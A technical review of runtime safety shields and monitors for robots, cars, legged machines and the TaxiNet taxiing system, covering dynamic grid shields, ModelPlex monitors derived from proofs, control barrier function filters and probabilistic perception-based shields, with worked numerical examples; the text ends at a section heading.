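A shield computed in advance enforces one fixed rule, but a robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each discovery changes what it must avoid. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that sees a square area around itself. On their coarsest grid, this area has 20 by 20 positions, each of which may contain an obstacle. Computing a shield for every arrangement in advance would mean solving $2^{400}$ games, and solving a new game at every step takes too long.

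Corsi and colleagues solve one game for each possible obstacle position, assuming there are no other obstacles, and combine the results while the robot moves. When the robot detects obstacles, the combined shield allows an action only if the shields for all their positions allow it. This can leave a state with no allowed action. In a narrow passage, for example, the shield for an obstacle on the left may allow only a right turn, and the shield for one on the right only a left turn. The computer therefore runs the removal procedure again to eliminate these dead ends and the states that lead to them. This is faster than starting from scratch because it can ignore every action that an individual shield has already ruled out. They prove that the combined shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch on the same grid, so combining shields causes no additional false blocks.

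The shield treats everything beyond the visible area as a wall, because obstacles there could trap the robot. This ensures that the robot always has a way to remain safe inside the area it has seen. After each step, the computer constructs a shield for the new view. If the robot's current state is not safe under the new shield, the computer keeps using the old one until a later view produces a shield under which the robot's state is safe. The proof assumes that obstacles do not move.

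On the finest of the three grids, the preparation took 19 minutes. While the robot was moving, an update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than recomputing the whole shield. The simulated robot chooses a new command every tenth of a second, which means that many updates would arrive late. The old shield remains valid as long as the obstacles stand still, so the robot could perhaps keep using it until the update is ready, but it would have to stay within the area it saw earlier.

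Corsi and colleagues observed no collisions, as they expected from the proof, but in some simulations the robot got stuck. Their shield guarantees that a safe action always exists, but not that any safe action brings the robot closer to its destination. Both the imaginary wall and the grid can rule out actions that would do so.

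## Monitors derived from a proved model of the physics

A computer calculates a grid shield for fixed parameter values, so it has to solve the whole game again if a car's brakes wear down. Designers who know the equations of motion can instead keep the parameters as symbols and prove that a rule of the form "accelerate only if the gap is larger than this expression" prevents collisions for every braking power, engine power and reaction time. This approach needs no grid cells, and at runtime the monitor only inserts measured values into a formula. ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, derives such formulas from a proved model, but somebody must first write down the equations and prove the rule.

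### A proof about a car and an obstacle

ModelPlex starts from a hybrid program, which combines ordinary program steps with differential equations. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use one for a train that must stop before a certain point on the track, and the same model fits a car approaching a stationary obstacle. The controller either brakes with deceleration $b$ or accelerates at $A$, and the car then moves for at most $\varepsilon$ seconds before the next decision:

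$$\bigl((a := -b\ \cup\ (?G;\ a := A));\ t := 0;\ \{x' = v,\ v' = a,\ t' = 1\ \&\ t \le \varepsilon \wedge v \ge 0\}\bigr)^{*}$$

Here $x$ is the car's position, $v$ its speed, $a$ its acceleration and $t$ a clock. The sign $\cup$ stands for a free choice, $?G$ allows acceleration only if the condition $G$ holds, and the star repeats the cycle any number of times. The program does not specify when or why the controller brakes. It therefore over-approximates every controller that makes this choice and accelerates only when $G$ holds, including a neural network.

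A car that brakes from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. The proof shows that the gap to the obstacle never falls below this distance. Braking preserves this property, because the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount. Accelerating for one period moves the car forward by $\varepsilon v + A\varepsilon^2/2$ and raises its speed to $v + A\varepsilon$, so the stopping distance grows while the gap shrinks. Adding up both effects gives the condition $G$:

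$$\text{gap} \ \ge\ \frac{v^2}{2b} + \left(1 + \frac{A}{b}\right)\left(\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2} + \varepsilon v\right).$$

The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check the argument for all positive values of $A$, $b$ and $\varepsilon$ at once. The result covers trips of any length. It also covers the moments between two decisions, which the proofs for grids did not cover.

### One wrong number

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), can accelerate at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. Its brakes can slow it at 4 m/s², but the designer has to choose the model's braking value without knowing this.

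| Braking assumed in the model | Gap required to accelerate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 42.8 m | misses at gaps from 42.8 to 53.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 53.0 m | correct |
| 3 m/s² | 70.0 m | false blocks at gaps from 53.0 to 70.0 m |

The proof is valid in all three rows, but with the optimistic figure, a car that accelerates when it is 42.8 metres from the obstacle and then brakes fully will hit it at about 9 m/s.

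The formula also shows which simplifications matter most. Doubling the control period to 0.2 seconds adds only 3 metres to the correct gap, whereas an error of 1 m/s² in the braking figure changes it by 10 or 17 metres, depending on the direction of the error. A designer with limited time should therefore measure the braking accurately before trying to shorten the control period with a faster computer.

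### Before the action and after it

ModelPlex produces two kinds of check. The first, a controller monitor, examines a decision before the car carries it out and accepts it if the program part of the model could have produced the same decision. For the car, this means braking with deceleration $b$, or accelerating at $A$ while $G$ holds. If the monitor rejects a decision, a fallback such as full braking replaces it. The monitor and the fallback together form an enforcer. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves that this keeps the system safe if the system was already in a safe state, the model allows the fallback, and the physics follows the model.

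A model monitor tests this last condition by checking whether the differential equations allow the change between measurements taken before and after a control period. Suppose the designer assumed braking of 5 m/s², and the car starts accelerating at a gap of 42.8 metres, then brakes from 20.2 m/s. The model predicts a speed of 19.7 m/s after a tenth of a second, but the sensor reads 19.8. The monitor raises an alarm, but by then the car has 38.8 metres left and needs 49.0 to stop.

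Mitsch and Platzer prove only that the fallback would have kept the system safe if it had started from the last state that fitted the model and the physics had followed the model from there. In the example, the fallback relies on the same wrong braking figure, so even an instant response would not help. The alarm is useful if it comes early, for instance when the driver touches the brakes on an empty road.

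An alarm from a model monitor doesn't necessarily mean danger. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proves that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height, using a model in which it loses no speed when it bounces. From this model, ModelPlex derives the check

$$2g(x^+ - x) = v^2 - (v^+)^2,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $x$ and $v$ are the ball's height and velocity, and the plus sign marks the values at the next measurement. The equation expresses conservation of energy. A real ball violates it at the first bounce because it loses energy, which makes it even less likely to rise too high. The alarm means only that the proof no longer applies to this ball.

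The formulas also assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Platzer describes a tool, VeriPhy, that translates the monitors into machine code and proves that the translation preserves the guarantee.

### A neural network on the motorway

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a neural network that follows another car in a single lane and chooses between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. The model now needs a braking figure for each car. To be safe, the monitor must use the weakest braking that the specification permits for its own car and the strongest braking that the car in front can achieve. KeYmaera X checks each proof in under two minutes, although Prebet and colleagues first had to write the proof scripts.

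The network was trained in a driving simulator in which other cars rarely brake hard. It was then tested behind a car that makes an emergency stop, with the brakes of the network's car at their guaranteed minimum. All runs started from states in which a crash was avoidable.

| Controller | Crashes in 1,000 runs | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 996 | 5.44 |
| Network with a monitor that replaces rejected actions by braking | 0 | 16.47 |
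| Network with a shield that picks its most probable permitted action | 0 | 16.47 |

The higher reward is only weak evidence that false blocks are rare, because almost any intervention is better than crashing. The shielded network also matched the best reward in ordinary traffic, which is stronger evidence because needless braking would have lowered the reward there.

The shield in the last row is Justified Speculative Control, which Nathan Fulton and Platzer introduced in 2018. It restricts the network only while a model monitor confirms that the surroundings behave as modelled. The simulator deviated from the model so often that this condition would have switched off the shield in most situations. Prebet and colleagues therefore weakened the model monitor to check only whether the car can still stay safe from its current state. This keeps the shield active when the motion doesn't fit the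 model, but in those cases the proof doesn't guarantee that the permitted actions are safe, so the absence of crashes is partly an experimental result.

Some of the differences between the model and the simulator were in what an action meant. In the simulator's default setting, "brake" lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, the command lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car still speeds up. A controller monitor that treats "brake" as always safe would accept the command. Prebet and colleagues changed the setting and trained a new network whose commands act directly on the acceleration.

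In other cases the simulator calculated the motion inaccurately. The proof implies that full braking prevents a crash from any state that satisfies its conditions, yet the car had braked fully in over 200 simulated crashes. The simulator calculates motion in short steps, and these crashes disappeared with shorter steps.

The monitor's formula can also be used to check a network before deployment, by searching all its possible inputs for a decision that the monitor would reject. Prebet and colleagues did this for a second network, trained with frequent emergency stops, that had completed 1,000 test runs without a crash. The search took 1.9 hours and led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary simulated traffic. This network had only two layers of 16 neurons, and the search effort grows exponentially with network size.

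### Imprecise brakes and imprecise sensors

So far the model has assumed that the car accelerates exactly as commanded and measures its position and speed without error. Mitsch and Platzer drop both assumptions. To allow for slipping wheels, their model has the controller choose an acceleration $u$, but the car's actual acceleration is $\tilde{u}$, which can differ from $u$ by at most $\Delta$. The proof must hold for every such $\tilde{u}$. In the example, if $\Delta$ is 0.5 m/s², the rule must use braking of 3.5 m/s² and acceleration of 2.5 m/s², and the required gap grows from 53.0 to 60.6 metres.

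The model monitor becomes more tolerant to the same degree. It cannot observe $\tilde{u}$, so it checks whether some value in the permitted range would explain the measured change in speed. Brakes that have weakened to 3.6 m/s² cause no alarm, and none is needed, because the wider gap already allows for weaker braking.

Sensor errors similarly increase the gap the car needs. If the distance reading may be wrong by up to 1 metre and the speed reading by up to 0.5 m/s, the controller must at least treat the obstacle as 1 metre closer and the car as 0.5 m/s faster than measured. The car then needs a measured gap of 56.6 metres. Mitsch and Platzer use a stricter condition, because the next reading may be wrong too, and every true value compatible with that reading must also be safe.

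The controller has to be safe for all true values compatible with a reading, but the model monitor accepts two successive readings if *some* pair of true values would fit the model. Slow drift can therefore go unnoticed. Suppose a sensor measures the constant speed of another aircraft with an error of at most $\Delta = 0.1$, and successive readings are 0.58, 0.44 and 0.36. A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings accepts them all, because errors can explain any difference up to 0.2. But the first reading implies a true speed of at least 0.48 and the third a speed of at most 0.46, so no constant speed fits both. In general, the true value can drift by up to $2\Delta(n+1)$ from the model's prediction over $n$ steps without an alarm.

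Mitsch and Platzer therefore add an estimator that keeps the range of true values compatible with all readings so far. After the first two readings, this range is 0.48 to 0.54, so the third reading triggers an alarm. The estimator stores only the two ends of the range instead of the whole history of readings. The range never widens and usually narrows, so later decisions can use smaller margins.

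In simulations with exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With imprecise sensors, they raised false alarms on about 2% of acceptable steps in a model of train control and about 7% in a model of a water tank. For the water tank, 6% of the steps that the monitor accepted should have caused an alarm.

Sensor uncertainty can also make the monitor much larger. A computer could not quickly evaluate phrases such as "there is a true value for which", so they must be removed from the check, which can lengthen the formula. For a robot that avoids obstacles, the formula grew from 513 to 10,980 operators, and deriving the monitor took about half an hour.

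All these guarantees hold only if the sensor error stays within its stated bound. When a camera fails to detect the obstacle, the error exceeds any useful bound, so such errors need to be modeled with probabilities.

### Acting while several models fit

A designer who does not know how strong the brakes are can also supply several models. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer give a learning agent a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The agent may take an action only if the controller monitors of all remaining candidates accept it. After each step, the agent discards every candidate whose model monitor rejects what happened.

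Suppose the candidate models for the car assume braking of 3, 4 and 5 m/s². At first the car must satisfy the model with the weakest braking, so it can accelerate only at gaps of at least 70.0 metres. The first time it brakes, its speed falls by 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second. This rules out the 3 and 5 m/s² models, and from then on the car can accelerate at gaps of at least 53.0 metres. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe throughout if one of the original candidates is accurate.

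However, the car learns nothing about its brakes until it uses them, because all three models predict the same motion before then. Fulton and Platzer therefore also describe an agent that sometimes prioritizes actions that are safe under every candidate model and would rule out at least one. In this example, the car could brake briefly while far from any obstacle. If such an action is always available for every wrong model, the probability that a wrong model remains tends to zero.

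They tested the method on a simulated cruise control system that keeps a safe distance from the car in front. An unknown factor, which could change between episodes, distorted the effect of each acceleration command. Over 1,000 training episodes, the agent with several models had 204 fewer crashes than Justified Speculative Control and earned more reward. It had no crashes, as the theorem predicts when the candidates include the right model. The experiment therefore supports the method under this assumption, but does not test what happens when the assumption fails.

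This approach fails if no candidate model is correct. For example, if the candidates assume braking of 3 and 5 m/s² and the real figure is 4, the first use of the brakes contradicts both models, and the agent discards them. The published algorithm permits an action if every remaining model permits it. With no models left, every action trivially meets this condition, so the agent would be unrestricted. A designer would have to add a rule for this case, such as braking at once, but none of the proofs would guarantee that braking is enough. Noise can also eliminate every model, because an exact model monitor may reject the right model after a slightly wrong measurement. The candidates therefore need margins for sensor and actuator errors.

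Discarding models permanently is also risky when conditions change. If the car has ruled out the weak-braking model on a dry road and it starts to rain, that cautious model is no longer in the set. Fulton and Platzer allow for changes the designer can foresee. In one of their tests, a car crosses a junction and then has to avoid a pedestrian, and the agent restores the full set of models between the two tasks. If it started to rain in the middle of a task, the agent would need some other signal to restore them.

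An automatic procedure can generate the candidates by changing a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle. This saves expert work, but a finite list can still omit the right value.

### Replacing the list with a range

Feng and colleagues replace the list with bounds on the unknown quantities. In one of their models, a commanded acceleration $u$ produces an actual acceleration of $\theta u + \varphi$, with $\theta$ and $\varphi$ unknown. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both and tightens them as measurements come in. Feng and colleagues require a proof that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. In the car example, measurements that raise the guaranteed braking from 3 to 3.8 m/s² would reduce the required gap from 70.0 to 55.7 metres, even if no list of candidates contained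 the value 3.8.

Because the measurements are noisy, each bound holds only with a certain probability. The designer sets a total risk of failure, such as one in a million, and each new bound uses up part of it. The agent may choose when to use this allowance and how to weight the measurements, but it must choose without seeing their values, because otherwise it could keep only the measurements that make the brakes look strong.

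The method still depends on the form of the equation. If the brakes fade as they heat up, $\theta$ is not constant, and bounds calculated from measurements on cold brakes may permit a gap that is too short for hot ones.

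## Safety filters that treat a robot as simpler than it is

A proved monitor such as ModelPlex needs an equation for how a vehicle responds to a command. Such a proof is rarely practical for a walking robot, which has a dozen or more motors, feet that strike and leave the ground, and often a neural network controlling its legs. But most such robots accept joystick-style commands, such as "forwards at half a metre per second". A safety filter can check and change these commands while treating the robot as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity. Engineers call the point a reduced-order model because it has far fewer variables than the full robot. A separate program, the tracking controller, makes the legs or propellers follow the command.

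The simple model treats the robot as a point that can stop instantly, which the real robot cannot do. The model therefore omits everything the robot does while it is still catching up with a command, and the filter will miss collisions that happen in that time unless its designer adds a margin.

### Changing a command as little as possible

The filter needs a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The distance to the nearest obstacle is a common choice. Such a function is a control barrier function if in every safe state some available command $u$ satisfies

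$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large and ever more slowly as it approaches zero. Even at the fastest permitted rate, $h$ shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

When a person or a learned policy asks for a command $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter solves

$$\min_u \ \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

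The filter passes a command unchanged if it already satisfies the condition. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from an obstacle straight ahead, $\alpha$ is 0.2 per second, and the operator asks for 1 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s sideways. The filter lowers the forward speed to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. For a point robot and a single obstacle, the solution is a one-line formula.

An engineer could in principle write a barrier function for the full robot, but Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, call finding a general method for complex systems an open problem. The 2022 survey by Könighofer and colleagues describes one approach that allows only affine functions (linear functions plus a constant), which are easy to compute but make the filter overly conservative. If the filter treats the robot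 as a point, the distance to an obstacle works as a barrier function without further design.

### Driving towards a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall a distance $d$ away. With $h = d$, the barrier condition caps its speed at $\alpha d$. If the robot changed speed instantly, as the simple model assumes, it would never hit the wall, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A designer using this model therefore has no reason to choose a small $\alpha$, and a large one gets the robot to its destination sooner.

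A real robot lags behind. Assume that its speed $v$ approaches the commanded speed at a rate proportional to the difference, $\dot v = (\alpha d - v)/\tau$. After a sudden change of command, the robot makes up about 63% of the difference in $\tau$ seconds. Since $\dot d = -v$, the distance obeys

$$\tau \ddot d + \dot d + \alpha d = 0.$$

The same equation describes a weight on a spring with friction. With a weak spring, the weight creeps back to its resting position, and with a strong one it swings past. For the robot, swinging past means hitting the wall. If it starts no faster than the cap, it stays clear of the wall only if

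$$\alpha \le \frac{1}{4\tau}.$$

With a lag of 0.1 seconds, $\alpha$ can be as high as 2.5 per second, which allows 5 m/s at a distance of 2 metres. With a lag of 0.5 seconds, the limits are 0.5 per second and 1 m/s. The table shows what happens if the robot starts 2 metres from the wall at the highest speed the filter allows and the operator keeps asking for full speed.

| $\alpha$ in the filter | Speed allowed at 2 m | Real lag 0.1 s | Real lag 0.5 s |
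|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 per second | 5 m/s | stays clear | hits the wall at 3.1 m/s |
| 0.5 per second | 1 m/s | stays clear, but loses time | stays clear |

Ignoring the lag can easily lead to the crash in the first row. The slow robot would hit the wall at 1.6 m/s even if it started from rest 2 metres away. If the designer overstates the lag, the filter produces false blocks. At 2 metres, it refuses every speed between 1 and 5 m/s, although the quick robot could handle them, so that robot takes 4.4 seconds instead of 0.7 to get within 20 centimetres of the wall.

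Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, simulated a Segway with the settings of the second row: a wall 2 metres away, a desired speed of 1 m/s and an $\alpha$ of 0.5. The filter used only the Segway's position, although a Segway must also control its tilt to stay upright. The Segway stopped in front of the wall.

### When the full robot inherits the guarantee

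The main theorem of Molnar and colleagues does not depend on the type of robot. It assumes that the difference between the actual and the commanded velocity shrinks exponentially at some rate $\lambda$. The full robot is then safe if

$$\lambda > \alpha$$

and it starts far enough from danger for its initial tracking error. In other words, the robot has to correct its errors faster than the filter lets it approach the obstacle.

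The proof combines distance and error in a single quantity. For the wall, let $e = v - \alpha d$ be the amount by which the robot exceeds the cap, and let $H = (\lambda-\alpha)d - |e|$. The distance shrinks at the rate $v = \alpha d + e$, and the error shrinks at a rate of at least $\lambda |e|$. Together these give $\dot H \ge -\alpha H$. This is the barrier condition again, so if $H$ starts positive it stays positive, and the distance is always more than $|e|/(\lambda-\alpha)$. A robot with $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ that starts 1.5 m/s above the cap therefore needs to start at least 1 metre from the wall.

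The lagging robot doesn't meet the theorem's assumption, because the cap keeps falling as the robot gets closer to the wall, so the command it tracks keeps changing. We therefore can't set $\lambda = 1/\tau$ and conclude that any $\alpha$ below $1/\tau$ is safe. That bound is four times the limit in the wall example. A tracking controller can avoid this problem by accounting for how the command will change, but the version that Molnar and colleagues give requires the robot's full equations of motion, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. For simpler controllers, they prove only that the robot stays within an enlarged safe set, so it may cross the original boundary by a limited amount.

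In one of their simulations, they steered a simple robot with a one-second lag around two round obstacles. The robot avoided them when $\alpha$ was 0.1 or 0.2, but failed when it was 0.5 or 1. The tempting rule would have allowed 0.5. The wall formula gives a limit of 0.25, which fits these results, although it describes a head-on approach rather than a path around a round obstacle.

Molnar and colleagues call their approach model-free because the filter contains no model of the full robot, but the right $\alpha$ still depends on how well the robot tracks commands. They suggest raising $\alpha$ gradually from zero. *Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to tracking errors that never vanish and gives similar advice for robots whose tracking controller is a black box. In its simulations, a quadrotor (a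 drone with four propellers) violated the safety rule with an $\alpha$ of 2 but not with 1 or 0.5. Choosing $\alpha$ this way is reliable only if the tests include the situations in which the robot tracks worst.

In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) replace some of this tuning with measurement. They train a neural network on data from the robot to estimate how fast its built-in controller removes errors. They also add a statistical bound on how often the robot fails to achieve that rate, so the resulting safety condition is probabilistic. They tested the method on a UR5e, an industrial robot arm.

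A filter that models the robot as a point may also choose a safe command that the real robot cannot carry out, because the robot has a top speed and a limit on how fast it can turn. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) addresses this for a four-legged robot, which it models as a unicycle that drives forwards and turns. The filter keeps the robot in states from which a fixed backup manoeuvre that respects these limits would take it to a known safe region in a set time.

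### Drones, quadrupeds and a robot on one leg

Molnar and colleagues tested the filter on a racing drone and on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom and 12 motors. Both used an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and reached their goals without hitting the obstacles. With this setting, the filter allows only 0.4 m/s towards an obstacle 2 metres away and, by the wall formula, would tolerate a lag of 1.25 seconds. The experiments show that one cautious setting works on two very different machines, but not how much it slows them down. Molnar and colleagues say they did not tune $\alpha$ for performance and could perhaps have raised it for the drone.

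The tests also made sensing easy by giving the robots the obstacles' positions, so the robots had to measure only their own. The A1 estimated its position by adding up its steps, assuming that its feet never slip. If they do slip, the robot may be closer to an obstacle than the filter calculates.

ARCHER, a robot that hops on one leg, is a harder case because it can hardly change its velocity while it is in the air. In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, a person steered it with a joystick without regard for the obstacles, and the filter, with an $\alpha$ of 0.4, kept it clear of them all. When Compton and colleagues tested their plain filter on the same robot, it broke the safety rule several times on its way to the goal. These results are compatible because the groups used different tracking controllers, and the filter of Cohen and colleagues included an extra margin for tracking errors.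 The safety of a value of $\alpha$ with one controller is therefore little evidence that it is safe with another.

### Learning how much margin to add

Lowering $\alpha$ slows the robot everywhere. The designer can instead keep a high $\alpha$ and add a margin $\delta$ to the barrier condition, which becomes $\dot h \ge -\alpha h + \delta$. In the wall example, this lowers the speed cap from $\alpha d$ to $\alpha d - \delta$.

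With $\alpha$ set to 2.5 and a margin of 1.5 m/s subtracted, the filter allows the robot with a lag of 0.5 seconds to move at 3.5 m/s when it is 2 metres from the wall, compared with 1 m/s for an $\alpha$ of 0.5 and no margin. Starting from 2 metres, the robot comes within 3 centimetres of the wall, backs away and settles at 60 centimetres. But if it starts at 4 metres, the cap is 8.5 m/s and it crashes. A fixed margin can be too small for a fast robot and needlessly large for a slow one, so it makes sense to let the margin depend on what the robot is doing.

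Compton and colleagues calculate such a margin by simulating the full robot. They start with no margin, simulate the next stretch of motion, find the worst violation of the barrier condition, increase the margin accordingly and repeat. They then train a neural network to predict the resulting margin from the robot's current state. The training penalises a margin that is too small more heavily than one that is too large. They also vary the robot's centre of mass between simulations, because its exact position is unknown and ARCHER's hops are very sensitive to it.

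With the learned margin, ARCHER crossed the same cluttered area without a violation. The margin grew while the robot was in the air and dropped when its foot touched the ground and the robot could change its velocity again. A single value of $\alpha$ would have to be low enough for the robot in the air, even while it was on the ground. Compton and colleagues prove that the exact margin is safe, but the proof doesn't extend to the network's estimate of it.

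*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) learns the correction from a real robot, the Unitree G1, instead of a simulator. The G1 is a humanoid 1.32 metres tall with 23 motorised joints. The team tested both its built-in walking controller and one they had trained by reinforcement learning. About six minutes of walking with each controller gave enough data to train a network that uses the last four states and commands to predict the error between commanded and actual motion.

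The filter uses this prediction in two ways. It shifts the command right if the robot tends to drift left, and it widens the safety margin when the predicted error varies a lot. The designer chooses an acceptable probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps, and the filter adjusts how conservative it is to match.

In tests with fixed obstacles, a plain filter produced both errors from the wall example. The robot either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach its goal. With the learned correction, it got past without contact and without always being so cautious. The probability bound is less reliable than the experiments might suggest, because Yang and colleagues prove the key step only for a single obstacle and estimate the size of the error from six minutes of their own recordings. A slippery floor could cause larger errors than any in that data.

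### What a fuller model costs

When Compton and colleagues simulated the full ARCHER robot during operation, they could update the margin only about 5 times per second, even with a single round of the calculation per update. The trained network updated it 100 times per second. Both versions kept the robot safe in the experiment, but the slower one could not follow changes within a single hop. However, the network must be trained before deployment, which requires many simulations running in parallel.

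Reachability analysis would be more thorough than either, because it determines for every state whether the robot can still avoid danger. Yang and colleagues say it often takes too much computation to be practical for two-legged robots, but they give no timings. The likely cause is the state explosion that also limits grid shields, since ARCHER has 16 state variables while the point on a plane has only two.

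Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Shield-Loco*, use a full physics model but avoid some of this computation. Their filter for a four-legged robot searches for new footholds only when it predicts a collision, and the search runs alongside the walking controller without delaying it. The filter substantially reduced safety violations in cluttered surroundings, both simulated and real. They chose the full model because a reduced one cannot represent the whole body. For example, a model that treats the robot as a point can miss a collision between its leg and a low obstacle.

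### Feet, falls and missing obstacles

No choice of $\alpha$ can protect against a danger that the simple model leaves out. If the rule covers only the torso's position, the filter will accept a command that keeps the robot away from the wall but makes it fall over. Designers can add the missing variable to the model. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) does this for the humanoid robot Digit, adding the sideways distance between its feet, which must be at least 8 centimetres when they land.

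In simulation, the filter reduced a measure of violations from 1.0 to 0.23 for a walking policy trained without regard to the rule. A policy trained with the barrier condition as part of its reward scored 0.13 without the filter and zero with it. Combining this training with the filter made the robot sway more from side to side and take longer to settle. The article describes these figures as measurements from individual trials, not guarantees for the full robot.

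*CBF-RL* (2025) removes the filter after training. While a humanoid learns to climb stairs, the method filters its actions and rewards safe behaviour, so that the finished policy can run without the filter. This avoids solving an optimisation problem at every control step, but the robot then has no filter to catch unsafe actions, and the Digit results suggest that training alone may leave some violations.

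A filter's map of the robot's surroundings is also a simplified model, and errors in the map can be larger than tracking errors. In *Layered Safety*, Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026) built a filter for four-legged and humanoid robots that detects obstacles with the robot's own sensors. It plans a short safe path, then continually corrects the velocity command. Both stages treat the robot as a rigid shape on a flat map, and the safety guarantee assumes accurate tracking.

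To test the map, they rolled a ball through the scene and used overhead video to determine which cells were occupied. A map made directly from the latest sensor readings marked only 11% of those cells as occupied, and a standard method that builds up confidence over time marked 25%. Their method, which also blurs the readings across neighbouring cells, marked 98%. The filter treats unmarked cells as free space, so with either of the first two maps it could have steered the robot into the ball while satisfying its barrier condition exactly. The 98% figure does not measure how often free cells were wrongly marked as occupied, since a map that marked every cell as occupied would score 100%.

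## Shields for an aircraft that sees the runway through a neural network

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A controller steers by these estimates, and the aircraft must stay within 8 metres and 35 degrees of the line. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimates were off by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. The network may also misread an unusual image completely, so shields for TaxiNet use the probability of each error instead of a fixed error limit like the one in ModelPlex.

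### A network reduced to a table

Engineers cannot model every image the camera might take, so Păsăreanu and colleagues replace both the camera and the network with a table. They sort headings into three classes, numbered 0 to 2, run the network on 11,108 images whose true class they know, and count how often it outputs each class.

| True heading | Network reports 0 | Network reports 1 | Network reports 2 |
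|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% (4,748 images) | 30.4% (2,139) | 2.1% (148) |
| 1 | 4.3% (91) | 95.7% (2,010) | 0% (0) |
| 2 | 37.7% (744) | 10.7% (211) | 51.6% (1,017) |

A second table covers the distance from the centre line. The tables stay the same size however many parameters the network has, which is the main attraction of the method.

The model of the aircraft is just as small. Five bands of sideways distance and three classes of heading give fifteen states, and a sixteenth stands for failure. If the bands are equally wide, each covers 3.2 metres of taxiway. The model leaves out the aircraft's speed and treats distance errors and heading errors as independent.

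The model's riskiest omission is probably the persistence of errors. It draws a new error for every image, but whatever confuses the network in one image is usually still there in the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If a designer pools equal numbers of both in one table, the error rate is 27.4%, and the chance of three wrong headings in a row under the model is 2.1%. The same calculation gives 9.8% for dark images alone and 0.07% for bright ones. A shield built on the pooled table would therefore be too lax in the dark and too strict in bright light.

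Watson and colleagues use a separate table for each lighting condition and derive a bound on the probability of failure that holds even if the order of the conditions is unknown. An expert has to list the conditions in advance and supply images for each. Watson and colleagues still assume that errors within one condition are independent, so their model leaves out correlated errors such as those caused by a dirty lens.

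The same assumption affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added, a check on the network that rejects 17.9% of images and has the aircraft take another after each rejection. According to the model, three rejections in a row happen only 0.6% of the time. If glare caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next two, so the aircraft may have to give up far more often than the model predicts.

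### Acting on a belief

A Markov decision process is a model that gives, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Earlier states and actions don't affect these probabilities. (Without actions, the model is a Markov chain, which comes up again with language-model agents.) The aircraft's controller also faces partial observability, which means it receives reports about the state but never the state itself. It can use these reports and its own past actions to calculate a belief, which assigns a probability to every state.

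Suppose headings 0 and 2 are equally likely and the network reports 2. The network makes this report 51.6% of the time when the heading is 2 and 2.1% of the time when it is 0. The probability of heading 2 therefore rises to 0.516/(0.516 + 0.021), or 96%. A report of 0 is much weaker evidence and raises the probability of heading 0 only to 64%.

Suppose a certain turn is safe at heading 2 and unsafe at heading 0. After a report of 2, a worst-case shield blocks the turn because heading 0 is still possible. A shield with a risk threshold allows the turn if the probability that it is safe is at least, say, 90%. This shield allows many actions that the worst-case shield would block, but about one in 25 of the turns it allows after this report would be unsafe.

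A worst-case shield needs to know only which states are still possible, not how probable each one is. It works well if the network's reports reliably rule states out. TaxiNet's reports rarely do, because almost any heading can produce almost any report, so the shield has to block every action that is unsafe in any of many states. The single zero in the table is also doubtful. None of the 2,101 images with heading 1 led to a report of 2, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.18%. A worst-case shield that relied on the zero would rule out heading 1 after a report of 2, and could then allow an action that is unsafe at that heading.

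### How more images free an action

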